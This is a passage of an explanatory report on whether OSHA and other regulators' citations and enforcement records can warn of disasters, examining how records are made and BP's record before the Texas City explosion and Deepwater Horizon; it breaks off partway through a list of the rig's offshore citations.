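# Regulatory citations and enforcement actions as warning signs of disaster

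## How an enforcement record is made and what it could predict

An enforcement record is everything an outsider can find, at a given date, about enforcement actions, the formal steps that regulators and prosecutors have taken against a firm or site for breaking rules. The most basic action is the citation, a regulator's written finding that a firm broke a specific rule. Others include fines, orders, settlements and prosecutions. Journalists and investigators usually turn to these records after a disaster, and often find a good deal in them. It is less clear how useful the records are beforehand, that is, how much more likely a disaster is at a firm that a regulator has already penalised than at a similar firm with a clean record.

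Four cases raise the question of whether a company's enforcement record can warn of disaster. BP's refinery at Texas City, Texas, had received citations from the federal workplace-safety agency over two decades when an explosion killed 15 people there in March 2005, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. BP also pleaded guilty in 2007 to an environmental crime over an oil spill in Alaska, less than three years before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded at its well in the Gulf of Mexico. Boeing settled a group of cases with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2015, and two of its new 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, already had federal convictions arising from a fatal gas explosion when one of its power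 lines started the Camp Fire in 2018. The question also applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, though their enforcement records are still short.

### From inspection to published record

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace-safety agency that cited Texas City, publishes its instructions to inspectors and a database of its inspections. An outsider can therefore trace most of what happens to a violation and see where information is lost.

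An enforcement record begins with an inspection. OSHA schedules some inspections in advance, under programmes aimed at known hazards such as combustible dust or chemical processing, and makes others after an accident, a complaint or a referral. In the 2025 fiscal year it made 13,962 planned inspections and 16,311 unplanned ones, of which 909 followed a death or catastrophe. OSHA's database lists the type of each inspection, the hours spent on it, and whether the inspector examined the whole site, part of it or only its paperwork. It does not record hazards in parts of a site that no inspector examined.

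The number of inspections also changes for reasons unrelated to any firm's conduct. OSHA's published total fell by 13 percent between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025. Deffebach, Kapoor and Keller (2026), in *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement*, describe a letter in which six Democratic senators reported a steeper fall of 20 percent from April to September 2025 compared with the same months of 2024, along with a 42 percent fall in citations for the gravest class of violation. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the senators' count of 23,531 inspections in those six months is hard to reconcile with OSHA's 30,273 for the whole fiscal year. Either way, a firm's record can have fewer entries because inspectors came less often.

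Next, an inspector finds a breach. Under OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, a citation requires documented evidence that employees were exposed to the hazard, normally within the previous six months. If no specific standard covers the hazard, the inspector can invoke the "general duty clause", which obliges employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. If the evidence doesn't meet the requirements of that clause either, the area office may send a hazard alert letter, which describes the danger and suggests a remedy. The letter is not a citation, so a regulator can know about a danger, and even have written to the firm about it, without having cited anyone.

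OSHA then classifies the violation.

| Class | What the class means | Maximum fine, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Other-than-serious | The likeliest accident or illness would probably not cause death or serious harm, but the condition bears directly on safety or health | $16,550 |
| Serious | Death or serious physical harm could well result, and the employer knew of the violation or could have known | $16,550 |
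| Willful | The employer intentionally disregarded the law or was plainly indifferent to safety | $165,514 |
| Repeated | OSHA had cited the employer before for the same or a substantially similar hazard, and that citation had become final | $165,514 |
| Failure to abate | The employer never corrected a hazard that OSHA had already cited | $16,550 for each day past the deadline |

The maximums are the ones OSHA lists for 2026. The penalty table in OSHA (2025) shows a minimum of $1,221 for a serious violation and $11,823 for a willful or repeated one.

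Inspectors classify a violation as "serious" based on how bad the injury would be if an accident happened. Under the manual, they leave the chance of an accident out of the classification and consider it later, when they judge the violation's gravity. The list of serious harms runs from amputation and cancer down to sprains and cuts that need stitches. A serious citation may therefore concern an unguarded edge thirty feet up, debris with broken glass in it, or a vessel full of flammable liquid, so the label alone does not predict disaster.

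The other classes carry more information about management. A violation can be willful even without malice if the employer knew, say, that its unguarded power presses had caused amputations and did nothing. If a willful violation of a standard caused a worker's death, OSHA can refer it for criminal prosecution. To decide whether a violation is repeated, OSHA normally looks back five years across all the employer's sites nationwide, but it counts only federal citations, not those from the many states that run their own safety agencies. The hazard must also match. An employer cited once for missing safety shoes and later for missing hard hats has broken the same standard twice, but under the manual the second violation does not count as repeated.

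The firm now has 15 working days to respond. It can accept the citation, meet the local area director for an informal conference, or contest the finding before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal. Most firms negotiate. *The art of the deal*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, reports that in fiscal 2015, 65 percent of inspections with a citation ended in an informal or expedited settlement, the average penalty reduction was 41.3 percent, and only about 7.4 percent of cases reached the Commission. The settlement chapter of OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* allows area directors to reclassify a willful violation as serious or a serious one as other-than-serious, change the deadline for repairs, cut the fine, or withdraw the citation. If the firm has already filed a contest, government lawyers join the negotiation.

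OSHA has a reason to settle, because a contest can delay the repair while workers remain exposed. The manual allows concessions only if the employer has fixed the hazard or promised to. A withdrawn citation may mean that the inspector was wrong, that the firm made the repair, or that the agency preferred a quick repair to a long dispute, and outsiders can rarely tell which. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, OSHA issued a serious citation to the Texas City refinery in 1992 and withdrew it in a 1994 settlement after the owner contested it. A withdrawn citation never becomes final, so OSHA cannot use it to classify a later violation as repeated.

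OSHA reduces fines even before employers start bargaining. *OSHA Needs to Evaluate the Impact and Use of Hundreds of Millions* (2010), an old but detailed audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, covers 49,192 inspections begun between July 2007 and June 2009. OSHA reduced the penalty on 98 percent of the citations, cutting $351.2 million from a total of $523.5 million. The average penalty per inspection fell from $10,642 to $3,499. Inspectors made $270.1 million of the reductions before issuing the citation, mostly because the employer was small, with further discounts for good faith and a clean history. Settlements and rulings removed the other $81.1 million. Area directors had not documented a justification for an estimated 49 percent of the informal settlement reductions.

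Penalty reductions can mislead anyone who ranks firms by fines. The database's "initial penalty" is the amount on the citation as issued, after the inspector's discounts. Comparing it with the "current penalty" would therefore show less than a quarter of the money OSHA had given up, based on the audit's totals. The discount for employer size also distorts comparisons between firms, because small employers received the largest reductions and, in the auditors' judgement, generally had the worst safety histories.

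OSHA posts what remains online, but the search tools and case pages can mislead readers. The default search covers only closed cases with a final order, according to OSHA's *Establishment Search Help*; open cases need a separate search, and their status can change daily. A new citation in an open federal case may not appear until five days after the employer receives it, and OSHA's *Inspection Information Search Help* gives 30 days for state cases. The total at the top of the page excludes violations deleted in a settlement, but OSHA's *Inspection Detail Definitions* explains that they are still listed further down, each marked with a "D".

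It can also be hard to tell which records belong to which company. OSHA built the database for its own staff, and warns on its *Establishment Search* page that different companies may have similar names. For anyone studying a large corporation, the bigger problem is that its sites may appear under subsidiaries, former owners and variant spellings. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that OSHA itself could not reliably track violations across a whole company.

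Offshore oil and gas has a parallel system. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) issues an "incident of noncompliance" when an operator breaks its rules. BSEE's *Incidents of Noncompliance (INCs)* sets out three grades: a warning; a component shut-in, which stops the use of a piece of equipment until the operator corrects the violation; and a facility shut-in, which stops the whole facility. BSEE's grades depend on how much of the operation has to stop, whereas OSHA's classes depend on possible injury and the employer's conduct. Operators have 60 days to appeal, and a fine is a separate, later decision. BSEE publishes annual summaries for the Gulf, and its staff already treat the record as a possible warning, reviewing the notices for runs of violations that together suggest a systematic failure.

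### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety specialists divide their measures into lagging and leading indicators. A lagging indicator, such as an injury rate, measures harm already done. A leading indicator, such as the share of equipment inspections that a plant completes on time, changes before harm occurs and so could serve as a warning.

The division is less clean in practice. Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading?*, followed 24,910 American mines from 2006 to 2017 and found that injuries and near misses in one year modestly predicted a fatal event at the same mine in the next, after allowing for hours worked. Each additional near miss was associated with 3 percent higher odds of a fatal event, each injury that led to lost working days with 2 percent, and each lesser reportable injury with 4 percent. Permanently disabling injuries had no significant effect. A fatal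 event also predicted more reported near misses the following year, though that could reflect more diligent reporting as much as more danger.

So a count of past harm can give some warning of future harm. It is unclear how far this extends to disasters, because most of the fatal events in the study killed one person, and the 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29, counted as a single event like the rest. The predictors were also incidents that the mines reported themselves, not inspectors' citations.

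A citation is partly a lagging indicator and partly a leading one. It records a past breach, sometimes after a fatal accident. But an inspector on a planned visit may find a breach before it has hurt anyone, and a citation issued after one accident still comes before any later one. A citation works as a warning if the cause of the breach remains after the repair. If a firm replaces a cited valve but keeps the maintenance budget that let the valve decay, the danger remains more or less the same.

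Some evidence suggests that such weaknesses last. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General identified 4,791 employers with serious violations in two or more inspections, and half of them had violated a similar standard again at a later inspection. The share is probably lower among all cited employers, because the auditors left out those with serious violations in only one inspection.

### Process safety and personal safety

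The kind of breach matters as much as the number of breaches. Personal safety measures, such as guardrails and hard hats, are meant to prevent everyday injuries like slips, falls and hands caught in machines. Process safety measures, such as relief valves, level alarms and tests of pipe thickness, are meant to prevent rare, large releases, fires and explosions. A site can be good at one kind of safety and poor at the other.

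Injury rates mostly measure personal safety, because ordinary accidents vastly outnumber explosions. In 1989 an explosion killed 23 people at the Phillips 66 petrochemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, in an industry that, according to OSHA, had fewer accidents than the rest of manufacturing. At Texas City, the injury rate before the 2005 explosion was a third of the industry average. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that injury rates do not effectively predict catastrophe and that OSHA should not use them to choose where to inspect. It recommended tracking leading and lagging indicators specific to process safety, such as overdue equipment inspections and near misses.

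Citation counts can mislead in the same way, since a missing guardrail and a badly designed relief system may both appear as one serious violation. The public record partly solves this problem because it lists the standard cited, so a reader can pick out citations under the separate process safety standard that OSHA adopted in 1992. Some process hazards fall under other standards, so the sorting still takes judgement.

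### The four outcomes of a prediction

To use an enforcement record as a warning, an analyst must turn it into a rule fixed in advance, such as "flag every refinery with a willful citation in the past five years". The analyst must also decide what counts as a disaster and how long to wait for one. Each refinery then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it was flagged and whether it had a disaster in that time.

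| | Disaster within the period | No disaster within the period |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged by the record** | Hit: the warning was there and the disaster came | False alarm: the warning was there but no disaster came |
| **Not flagged** | Miss: the disaster came without a warning in the record | Correct all-clear: no warning and no disaster |

Loosening the rule so that any serious citation raises a flag would turn some misses into hits but add false alarms. Tightening it would do the opposite. Which error is worse depends on what a flag triggers, because inspecting a sound refinery costs far less than closing it.

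The base rate is the share of all comparable firms or sites, flagged or not, that suffer a disaster in the period. A rule is informative only if disasters are more common among the flagged sites than this overall share. Counting hits cannot show this, because a rule that flagged every refinery would never miss a disaster but would not separate the dangerous refineries from the safe ones. Texas City, Deepwater Horizon, Boeing and Pacific Gas and Electric can at best supply hits, because each is famous for a disaster. Firms with similar records and no disaster are false alarms, and counting them means looking at companies that never made the news.

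## OSHA citations at BP Texas City before the 2005 explosion

The Texas City refinery was the third largest in the United States. Amoco owned it until merging with BP in 1999. On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting the refinery's isomerisation unit, which made ingredients for high-octane petrol, after a maintenance shutdown. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower for more than three hours without letting any out. An instrument showed the level falling while the tower filled, and a high-level alarm failed to sound. Liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower, and its weight raised the pressure lower down until three relief valves opened.

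The relief valves emptied into a blowdown drum, which vented to the open air through a 113-foot stack. A safer design has a larger drum to hold the liquid and a flare to burn the vapour. The blowdown system at Texas City dated from the 1950s. Its drum was too small, and neither Amoco nor BP had ever connected the system to a flare. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) estimated that about 7,600 gallons of liquid shot out of the stack in just under two minutes. The vapour ignited, probably from an idling pickup truck, and the explosion killed 15 contract workers in and around nearby trailers and injured 180 other people. The Board judged that a flare system would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe.

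### Twenty years of inspections

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board searched OSHA's records for the 20 years before the explosion and found at least 10 incidents at the site, with 10 deaths. BP's internal documents list 11 deaths. Over the same period, OSHA cited the refinery for three willful and 82 serious violations, proposed $270,255 in penalties and collected $77,860, or 29 percent. The collected penalties averaged about $916 per violation and less than $4,000 a year. The refinery made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004.

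It is hard to say how alarming these totals should have looked. Three willful violations are a bad sign in any record. But 85 violations in 20 years is about four a year at a site with 30 process units, and an outsider couldn't tell whether that was high without counts from other large refineries. The totals also mix process safety with everyday hazards. The deaths stand out more. In the 30 years before the 2005 explosion, 23 workers died at the site, roughly one every 16 months.

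Nearly all of OSHA's inspections at Texas City came after something had gone wrong, so the record there was mostly a lagging indicator. OSHA made one planned process safety inspection, in 1998. All the others were unplanned, and unplanned inspections are usually shorter and narrower because inspectors concentrate on whatever brought them there. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004, and OSHA made no planned inspection that year.

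The violation and penalty totals leave out the worst of the 2004 accidents. In September, three workers opened a pipe joint in a unit called Ultraformer No. 3, believing they had isolated the line. A leaking valve had let pressure build up undetected, and the hot water and steam that escaped burned all three, two of them fatally. Environmental Resource Center's *OSHA Cites BP $109,500 Following Fatal Texas City Accident* (2005) reports that OSHA cited BP for one alleged willful violation and seven serious ones. The item is dated 28 March 2005, five days after the explosion. If OSHA kept to its usual six-month limit, it had issued the citations by early March. BP would then have had 15 working days to respond, so the case was probably still open when the refinery exploded.

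BP settled the case that autumn for $102,500, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP to pay $21 million in Texas City refinery settlement* (2005). The fine exceeded the total OSHA had collected from the site in the previous 20 years. In March 2005, a search limited to closed cases, as OSHA's default online search is today, would have missed the most recent and most serious evidence.

The case also shows how hard it is to sort citations by type. OSHA attributes the two deaths to a breakdown in the refinery's lockout and tagout programme, the procedure for isolating equipment before anyone works on it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted the accident as a process safety failure, though it might well be classed as a personal safety failure instead. OSHA's own process safety standard covers only listed hazardous chemicals, which do not include hot water.

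### The 1992 citation

OSHA had once cited the refinery for the kind of equipment that failed in 2005. On 30 March 1992, OSHA issued a serious citation for nine relief valves on vessels in Ultraformer No. 3, the unit where two workers later died. It alleged that the valves did not discharge to a safe place and exposed employees to flammable and toxic vapours. It listed a closed system with a flare as one acceptable remedy.

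Amoco contested the citation, arguing that the design was consistent with industry standards, and settled with OSHA in March 1994. OSHA agreed to withdraw the citation. In return, Amoco stipulated that it had analysed the conditions under Recommended Practice 521, a guide from the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association. It also stipulated that the hazards did not exist or that it had corrected them. The settlement gave OSHA and its consultants the right to enter the refinery and check the analysis. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, OSHA never made a follow-up inspection.

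The industry guide that Amoco used to defend its equipment to OSHA was a weak test of whether a blowdown drum was safe, and it was less strict than Amoco's own rules. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later reviewed the 1997 edition (Amoco had used an earlier one) and noted that it covered 16 causes of excess pressure but not the overfilling of a vessel. The guide did not discuss a drum with an open stack that took the discharge of many relief valves, or mention that a flare is inherently safer. It usually let designers ignore large discharges of liquid if the liquid could be removed "promptly", which it did not define. Amoco's safety standard, first issued in 1977, barred new blowdown systems that vented to the air and required refineries to replace old ones when they outgrew them or made major modifications.

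It is debatable whether the citation was a true warning of the 2005 explosion, because it concerned a different drum in a different unit, and the danger OSHA described was escaping vapour rather than a flood of liquid. Adding a flare to Ultraformer No. 3 alone would not have changed the isomerisation unit. Drums of this kind were also common. After the explosion, BP found 22 blowdown systems at its five American refineries, 17 of which handled flammable material. A rule that flagged every refinery with such a drum would probably have produced more false alarms than correct warnings.

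But the two drums shared a design, a site and an owner, and the same remedy would have worked for both. The isomerisation unit had also already had a dangerous release. On 12 February 1994, a month before the settlement, a different tower in the unit overfilled and a large amount of vapour escaped from the blowdown stack, which Amoco replaced with similar equipment in 1997. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board documented eight serious releases from the unit's blowdown system between 1994 and 2004. Two involved fires, and six formed vapour clouds at or near ground level that could have exploded if ignited. The refinery logged five of the eight as environmental releases and did not record the other three in any database.

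When investigators presented preliminary findings in October 2005, they included the citation among six key safety issues, as Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion* (2005) reported, but by then they knew which drum had failed. In 1992 the citation correctly warned the owner about a dangerous design. It gave an outsider little help in predicting a disaster, because it did not identify the drum that would fail or suggest when. After March 1994, the outsider would have found a withdrawn citation and the company's assurance that the hazard was gone.

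The withdrawal may have affected more than Ultraformer No. 3. Between 1991 and 2003, before and after the withdrawal, Amoco and then BP repeatedly considered replacing blowdown stacks or connecting them to flares. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board traced the outcome of each proposal.

| Date | Opportunity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Eliminate stacks that vented to the air at Amoco's refineries | Planners left out separate funding because they thought regulators unlikely to require the change |
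| 1993 | Replace all the site's stacks with flares as part of a wider waste project | Amoco declined to fund the project, which would have cost $400 million |
| 1997 | Replace the isomerisation unit's drum and stack | Amoco installed similar equipment without a flare, contrary to its own standard |
| Early 2002 | Connect the isomerisation unit to a flare line planned for a neighbouring unit | The refinery manager chose a smaller line that saved $150,000, citing financial pressure and uncertainty about future regulation |
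| 2002–03 | Send the isomerisation drum's discharge to a flare to reduce benzene emissions | Engineers lacked an up-to-date study of the relief valves and chose another option, which managers later cancelled |

Cost was the main obstacle to installing a flare throughout, but in 1992 and 2002 managers also considered what regulators were likely to require. If the citation had become final in 1994, managers in 2002 would have had more reason to expect regulators to require flares. Under the rules in OSHA's current manual, the agency could also have cited a similar drum elsewhere on the site as a repeated violation, with a much higher maximum fine, during the five years after the citation became final. It is uncertain whether the threat of such a fine would have outweighed the cost of a flare.

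### How OSHA chose sites to inspect

During the 1990s OSHA began collecting injury data from individual workplaces, which helped it direct planned inspections to sites with high injury rates. Texas City's rate was only a third of the industry average, so it did not appear to be one of these sites.

The injury rate is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year, and the way employers calculate it helps to explain how a site with so many deaths could look safe. OSHA's version excludes deaths. BP counted each death the same as an injury, so the three deaths in 2004 could barely move the figure. In July 2004, the site's managers reported their "best ever" injury rate to a senior BP executive. Four months earlier, a ruptured furnace pipe had caused a $30 million fire, and in May a contractor had fallen to his death.

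BP's executives made the same mistake as OSHA by relying on a misleading injury rate. A BP vice president told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that they had considered stepping in at Texas City but did not because the rate had improved. OSHA could not act as an independent check on the company's judgement while it relied on the same number.

OSHA had known since the 1980s that finding potential catastrophes required a different method from its usual check against the rules, a conclusion it reached after 40 trial inspections of chemical plants in 1985 and 1986. After the Phillips 66 explosion in 1989, it promised to consider catastrophic risk when setting its priorities. When its process safety standard took effect in 1992, OSHA made a new, more thorough inspection the main way of enforcing it. Inspectors were to check that a site had a process safety programme and that the programme met the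 standard. They were also to use interviews, data samples and visits to the plant to check that staff followed the programme.

Each of OSHA's ten regions was supposed to propose five sites a year for these inspections, which would have produced about 500 proposals in a decade. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that federal OSHA made only nine planned inspections of this kind in the targeted industries between 1995 and March 2005, none at a refinery. State agencies made 48, including six at refineries. The region that includes Texas had 51 refineries, more than any other, and received two planned inspections, neither at a refinery.

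An official in OSHA's Houston South office told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that the office had the country's only fully trained and experienced process safety team, with three or four inspectors. The same office investigated the September 2004 deaths at Texas City, but OSHA did not use the team for a full planned inspection of the refinery.

Many other refineries under federal OSHA had probably had less process safety scrutiny than Texas City. Texas City's planned inspection in 1998, under a separate local programme, appears to be the only planned process safety inspection that federal OSHA made at any refinery between 1995 and the explosion. The lack of process safety citations at another refinery would therefore have been little evidence of its safety, and comparing the two records could have been unfair to Texas City.

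Other regulators inspected refineries more often than OSHA did. California inspected every refinery each year. British inspectors spent between 80 and 150 days a year on each of the country's nine refineries, in teams that included mechanical, electrical and process safety specialists. A clean record is stronger evidence of safety after inspections like these. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged OSHA to make more comprehensive planned inspections and to choose sites partly by process safety indicators, such as how promptly a refinery completes the repairs and other actions recommended in its own safety reviews.

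### What BP's own audits found

BP's internal safety indicators at Texas City were getting worse before the explosion. In 2002 a new site director ordered a study of the refinery. The study counted more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001, found that many equipment inspections were overdue, and reported "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident". A second analysis that year linked the refinery's condition to a decade of cuts. Maintenance spending had fallen by 41 percent between 1992 and 1999.

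In a 2003 maintenance review, the part of the refinery containing the isomerisation unit scored below the minimum acceptable level on 22 of 24 elements. Leaks and other losses of containment across the refinery rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Late in 2004, consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees and found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". A safety plan dated 15 March 2005, eight days before the explosion, listed "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months" as a key risk.

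OSHA's public record did not include several known safety problems at the refinery, some of which breached OSHA's rules. In March 2004, BP's process safety auditors reported that many relief valves lacked the design calculations required by OSHA's process safety standard. People at the refinery had known about this problem for roughly ten years. BP also could not produce evidence that anyone had done the required study of the relief system for the tower that overfilled. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, that study was 13 years overdue by 2005. An inspector could have discovered this by asking BP for the study.

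Internal warnings also require caution. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reviewed more than 30,000 documents after the disaster, when it knew what to look for, and a search that large might turn up alarming memos at many old refineries. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker found material process safety deficiencies at all five of BP's American refineries, but only Texas City had suffered an explosion on this scale.

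Some of BP's figures set Texas City apart from other refineries. In August 2004 the site's process safety manager reported that Texas City had accounted for more than 90 percent of BP's refining losses from process safety incidents so far that year. An industry benchmark for 2004 ranked it 79th of 82 American refineries for mechanical availability, a measure of how much processing time a plant loses to maintenance. Outsiders reading OSHA's citations had no comparable ranking.

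### The penalty after the explosion

On 22 September 2005 OSHA announced a $21,361,500 fine against BP. Oil & Gas Journal quoted a statement that this was nearly double the next largest fine in the agency's history, and it remained the record until OSHA proposed a larger penalty against BP in 2009. The fine was 274 times what OSHA had collected from the refinery in the previous two decades. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Texas City Refinery Update* (2006) reports 303 willful violations, while the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports 301. OSHA had cited the refinery for three willful violations in the preceding 20 years, or four counting the one alleged after the September 2004 accident.

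The contrast is real but smaller than these numbers suggest. OSHA used a procedure for "egregious" cases, in which it penalises each instance of a violation separately instead of grouping similar ones. EHS Today's *BP to Pay $21.4 Million OSHA Fine for Fatal Texas Explosion* (2005) reports that 167 of the willful citations, and more than half the fine, concerned one problem, the use of electrical equipment that was not "intrinsically safe" (designed so that it cannot ignite flammable vapour). Without those, 136 willful violations remain. OSHA may also have judged BP's conduct more severely after 15 deaths. *BP assessed record fine for fatal Texas blast* (2006) reports that BP denied wrongdoing and blamed employees at the plant.

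OSHA could have found the breaches before March 2005. One citation was for failing to compile written process safety information, and BP's auditors had reported the same kind of gap a year earlier. The relief valve study had been missing since the early 1990s. OSHA looked more closely in 2005, but it did not carry out a comprehensive inspection of the refinery's other 29 process units, even after a pipe failure a few months after the explosion caused a reported $30 million in damage and another incident caused $2 million more. The settlement instead required BP to hire an outside expert to audit process safety across the refinery.

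## BP's record in Alaska and Texas before Deepwater Horizon

Five years after the Texas City explosion, BP had a second disaster in another part of its business. It was drilling a deepwater well called Macondo in the Gulf of Mexico with the Deepwater Horizon, a rig leased from Transocean. Halliburton had cemented the well. On 20 April 2010, while the crew was preparing to close the well temporarily, it blew out, and oil and gas flowed up it uncontrolled. The blowout preventer, a device meant to shut the well in an emergency, failed to stop the flow. The explosion and fire killed 11 workers, and the spill lasted 87 days.

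Before Deepwater Horizon, BP had a long enforcement record, but most of it concerned a refinery in Texas and pipelines in Alaska. The citations at the Texas City refinery at least concerned the same site as the 2005 explosion. An outsider could have seen BP's record as a warning of Deepwater Horizon only by assuming that failings in one division were evidence of failings in another. That could be true if the parent company was the cause, for example through the budgets it set, but not if each division's safety depended mainly on its own managers, contractors and regulators.

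### The company's record on 19 April 2010

BP's first federal conviction in Alaska came from Endicott, an artificial gravel island off the North Slope, the state's Arctic oil region. From 1993 to 1995, employees of a contractor, Doyon Drilling, dumped waste oil, paint thinner and toxic solvents by injecting them down the outer rims of oil wells. BP Exploration (Alaska), the subsidiary that ran the field, did not report the dumping as soon as it learned of it. In September 1999 the subsidiary pleaded guilty to one felony and admitted that it had not provided adequate oversight, audits and funding. The Department of Justice's *BP Exploration [Alaska] Pleads Guilty To Hazardous Substance Crime* (1999) puts the total cost at $22 million. This included a criminal fine of $500,000, the legal maximum, along with $6.5 million in civil penalties and $15 million for a new environmental management system.

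According to the Department of Justice's *BP Exploration [Alaska] Sentenced for Environmental Crime* (2000), the court put the subsidiary on probation for five years and ordered it to set up the new system at all of its parent's American sites for oil exploration, drilling and production, including those in the Gulf of Mexico. Ten years before the blowout, prosecutors and a judge thus treated dumping at one Alaskan island as a reason to supervise BP's drilling in the Gulf. But the case concerned waste disposal and reporting, not well control, and the probation ended before BP's next offence in Alaska.

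BP also had a conviction in Britain for an offshore accident, which a search of American databases would have missed. In November 2003 a gas line ruptured on its Forties Alpha platform in the North Sea and flooded the platform with methane, which did not ignite. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the presidential Oil Spill Commission's 2011 report on Deepwater Horizon, records that BP admitted breaking the law by letting pipes corrode and paid a $290,000 fine. Because this was a process safety failure at sea, in some ways it resembled Deepwater Horizon more than the accidents in Alaska and Texas did.

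On 2 March 2006 a worker driving near a pipeline at Prudhoe Bay, on the North Slope, smelled oil that had spread under the snow. About 5,054 barrels had leaked through an almond-sized hole, according to the Department of Justice's *BP Exploration Alaska to Pay $25 Million Penalty for Alaskan North Slope*, and it was the region's largest spill up to then. The leak may have gone unnoticed for up to five days.

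The hole had taken years to form. Sediment had settled about six inches deep in the 34-inch pipe and sheltered bacteria from the moving oil and the anti-corrosion chemicals. The bacteria produced acid that ate into the steel. Operators can clear such sediment by sending a device called a pig through the pipe, and a "smart" pig can also measure corrosion. *BP fined $20 million for pipeline corrosion* (Loy, 2007) reported that BP had last run a pig through this line in 1998. Prosecutors told Loy that BP had not done so since then partly to save money.

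On 15 March 2006, the federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), issued a corrective action order requiring BP to repair or replace pipelines. In August a second leak released about 24 barrels, and BP shut down half the field because it could not guarantee the condition of the line. BP did not fully comply with the order. PHMSA and the Environmental Protection Agency referred the matter to the Justice Department, which sued in March 2009, according to PHMSA's *Enforcement Action Details*. The suit was still open when the Deepwater Horizon exploded.

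The criminal case over the spill ended sooner. WaterTech Online's *British Petroleum Exploration (Alaska) pleads guilty to violation of Clean Water Act* (2007) reports that the subsidiary pleaded guilty on 29 November 2007 to negligently discharging oil, a misdemeanour, and that the judge sentenced it the same day. The $20 million penalty consisted of a $12 million fine, $4 million in restitution to Alaska and $4 million for Arctic research and activities. The judge also imposed three years' probation, so the subsidiary was still on probation at the time of the Deepwater Horizon blowout.

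BP agreed to that plea in October 2007, on the same day that it settled two other federal cases. It agreed to plead guilty to a felony over the Texas City explosion and pay $50 million, and to pay $303 million over the manipulation of propane prices. Bolstad's *BP agrees to $20 million for Prudhoe spill* gives the combined total as $373 million. More than four-fifths of that came from the propane case, which did not involve physical danger. A ranking of oil companies by total penalties would therefore have placed BP high mainly because of propane price manipulation.

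OSHA proposed the largest safety penalty, $87.43 million, in October 2009, again over the Texas City refinery. The settlement after the 2005 explosion had given BP four years to correct hazards there, and OSHA inspected the refinery from May to October 2009 before proposing the fines. The U.S. Department of Labor said they covered 270 failures to abate hazards, each penalized at $7,000 a day for 30 days, and 439 new willful violations. The new violations involved pressure relief systems and other parts of process safety.

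OSHA's proposed total was slightly too high because a clerical error had duplicated 29 of the failures to abate, according to its *BP History Fact Sheet*. After government lawyers found the mistake in November 2009, the proposal fell to about $81 million. BP was also contesting all the citations, as EHS Today's *BP Texas City Refinery Contests OSHA Citations* (2009) reported, so none was final by April 2010.

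The most troubling part of BP's record, even as an allegation, was OSHA's claim that the company had left hazards uncorrected after 15 deaths, despite a signed agreement and repeated inspections. If this was true, BP's managers might have responded to known dangers the same way outside the refinery. The number of violations is less informative, because OSHA had inspected the refinery 17 times in four years, far more closely than before 2005, and again counted each instance separately. Four more workers had died there since the explosion. Three of those deaths involved everyday hazards (a scissor lift, a light circuit and a front-end loader). The fourth worker died when the top of a pressure vessel blew off, and OSHA issued four serious process safety citations.

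A month after OSHA's announcement, on 29 November 2009, a BP operator on a routine check found a ruptured 18-inch pipeline at the Lisburne field on the North Slope. Ice had built up in the line until it split. The Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation's *Situation Report* (2009) gives BP's preliminary estimate of the spill as 45,828 gallons of crude oil, water and gas. In April 2010 an outsider could have found a record of the spill in the state's files, but apparently no determination that BP had broken a rule.

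Some well-known entries in BP's record date from after the blowout, so they could not have warned anyone of it.

| Case | Position on 19 April 2010 | After the blowout |
|---|---|---|
| Prudhoe Bay spills | Guilty plea, probation and a pending civil suit | May 2011: BP agreed to a $25 million civil penalty and a pipeline safety programme costing an estimated $60 million |
| Texas City repairs | Proposed penalties, all contested | August 2010: BP agreed to pay $50.6 million for the failures to abate |
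| Lisburne spill | Spill reported to the state | November 2010: BP's probation officer asked the court to revoke its probation; December 2011: the judge found no violation |

The Lisburne case shows how hindsight can also make an old accident look worse. ProPublica's *BP probation officer asks judge to revoke probation* reported that the petition accused BP of negligence before the spill. Prosecutors argued that BP had ignored alarms and that a similar pipe had frozen and ruptured in 2001. But Loy's *Judge rules BP didn't violate probation* reported that the judge ruled they had not proved criminal negligence. ABC13's *Federal judge ends BP's probation for Alaska spill* quotes his ruling that neither corrosion nor improper maintenance had caused the rupture. A reviewer in late 2010 might reasonably have counted Lisburne as a repeat of Prudhoe Bay, but a year later that would have looked like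 a mistake.

### The record offshore

BP's record in the Gulf of Mexico looked much better. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling before BSEE, had issued the Deepwater Horizon only a few citations since the rig arrived there in September 2001.

Published counts vary between five and six. The Associated Press, in an investigation that Fox News carried in May 2010, obtained a list of six from the agency:

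- **16 May 2002:** two citations, for not holding well control drills as required and for not carrying out all work safely.
- **16 July 2002:** a shutdown of the rig, because the crew had not pressure-tested parts of the blowout preventer.
- **19 September 2002:** a warning about incomplete records of blowout preventer tests.
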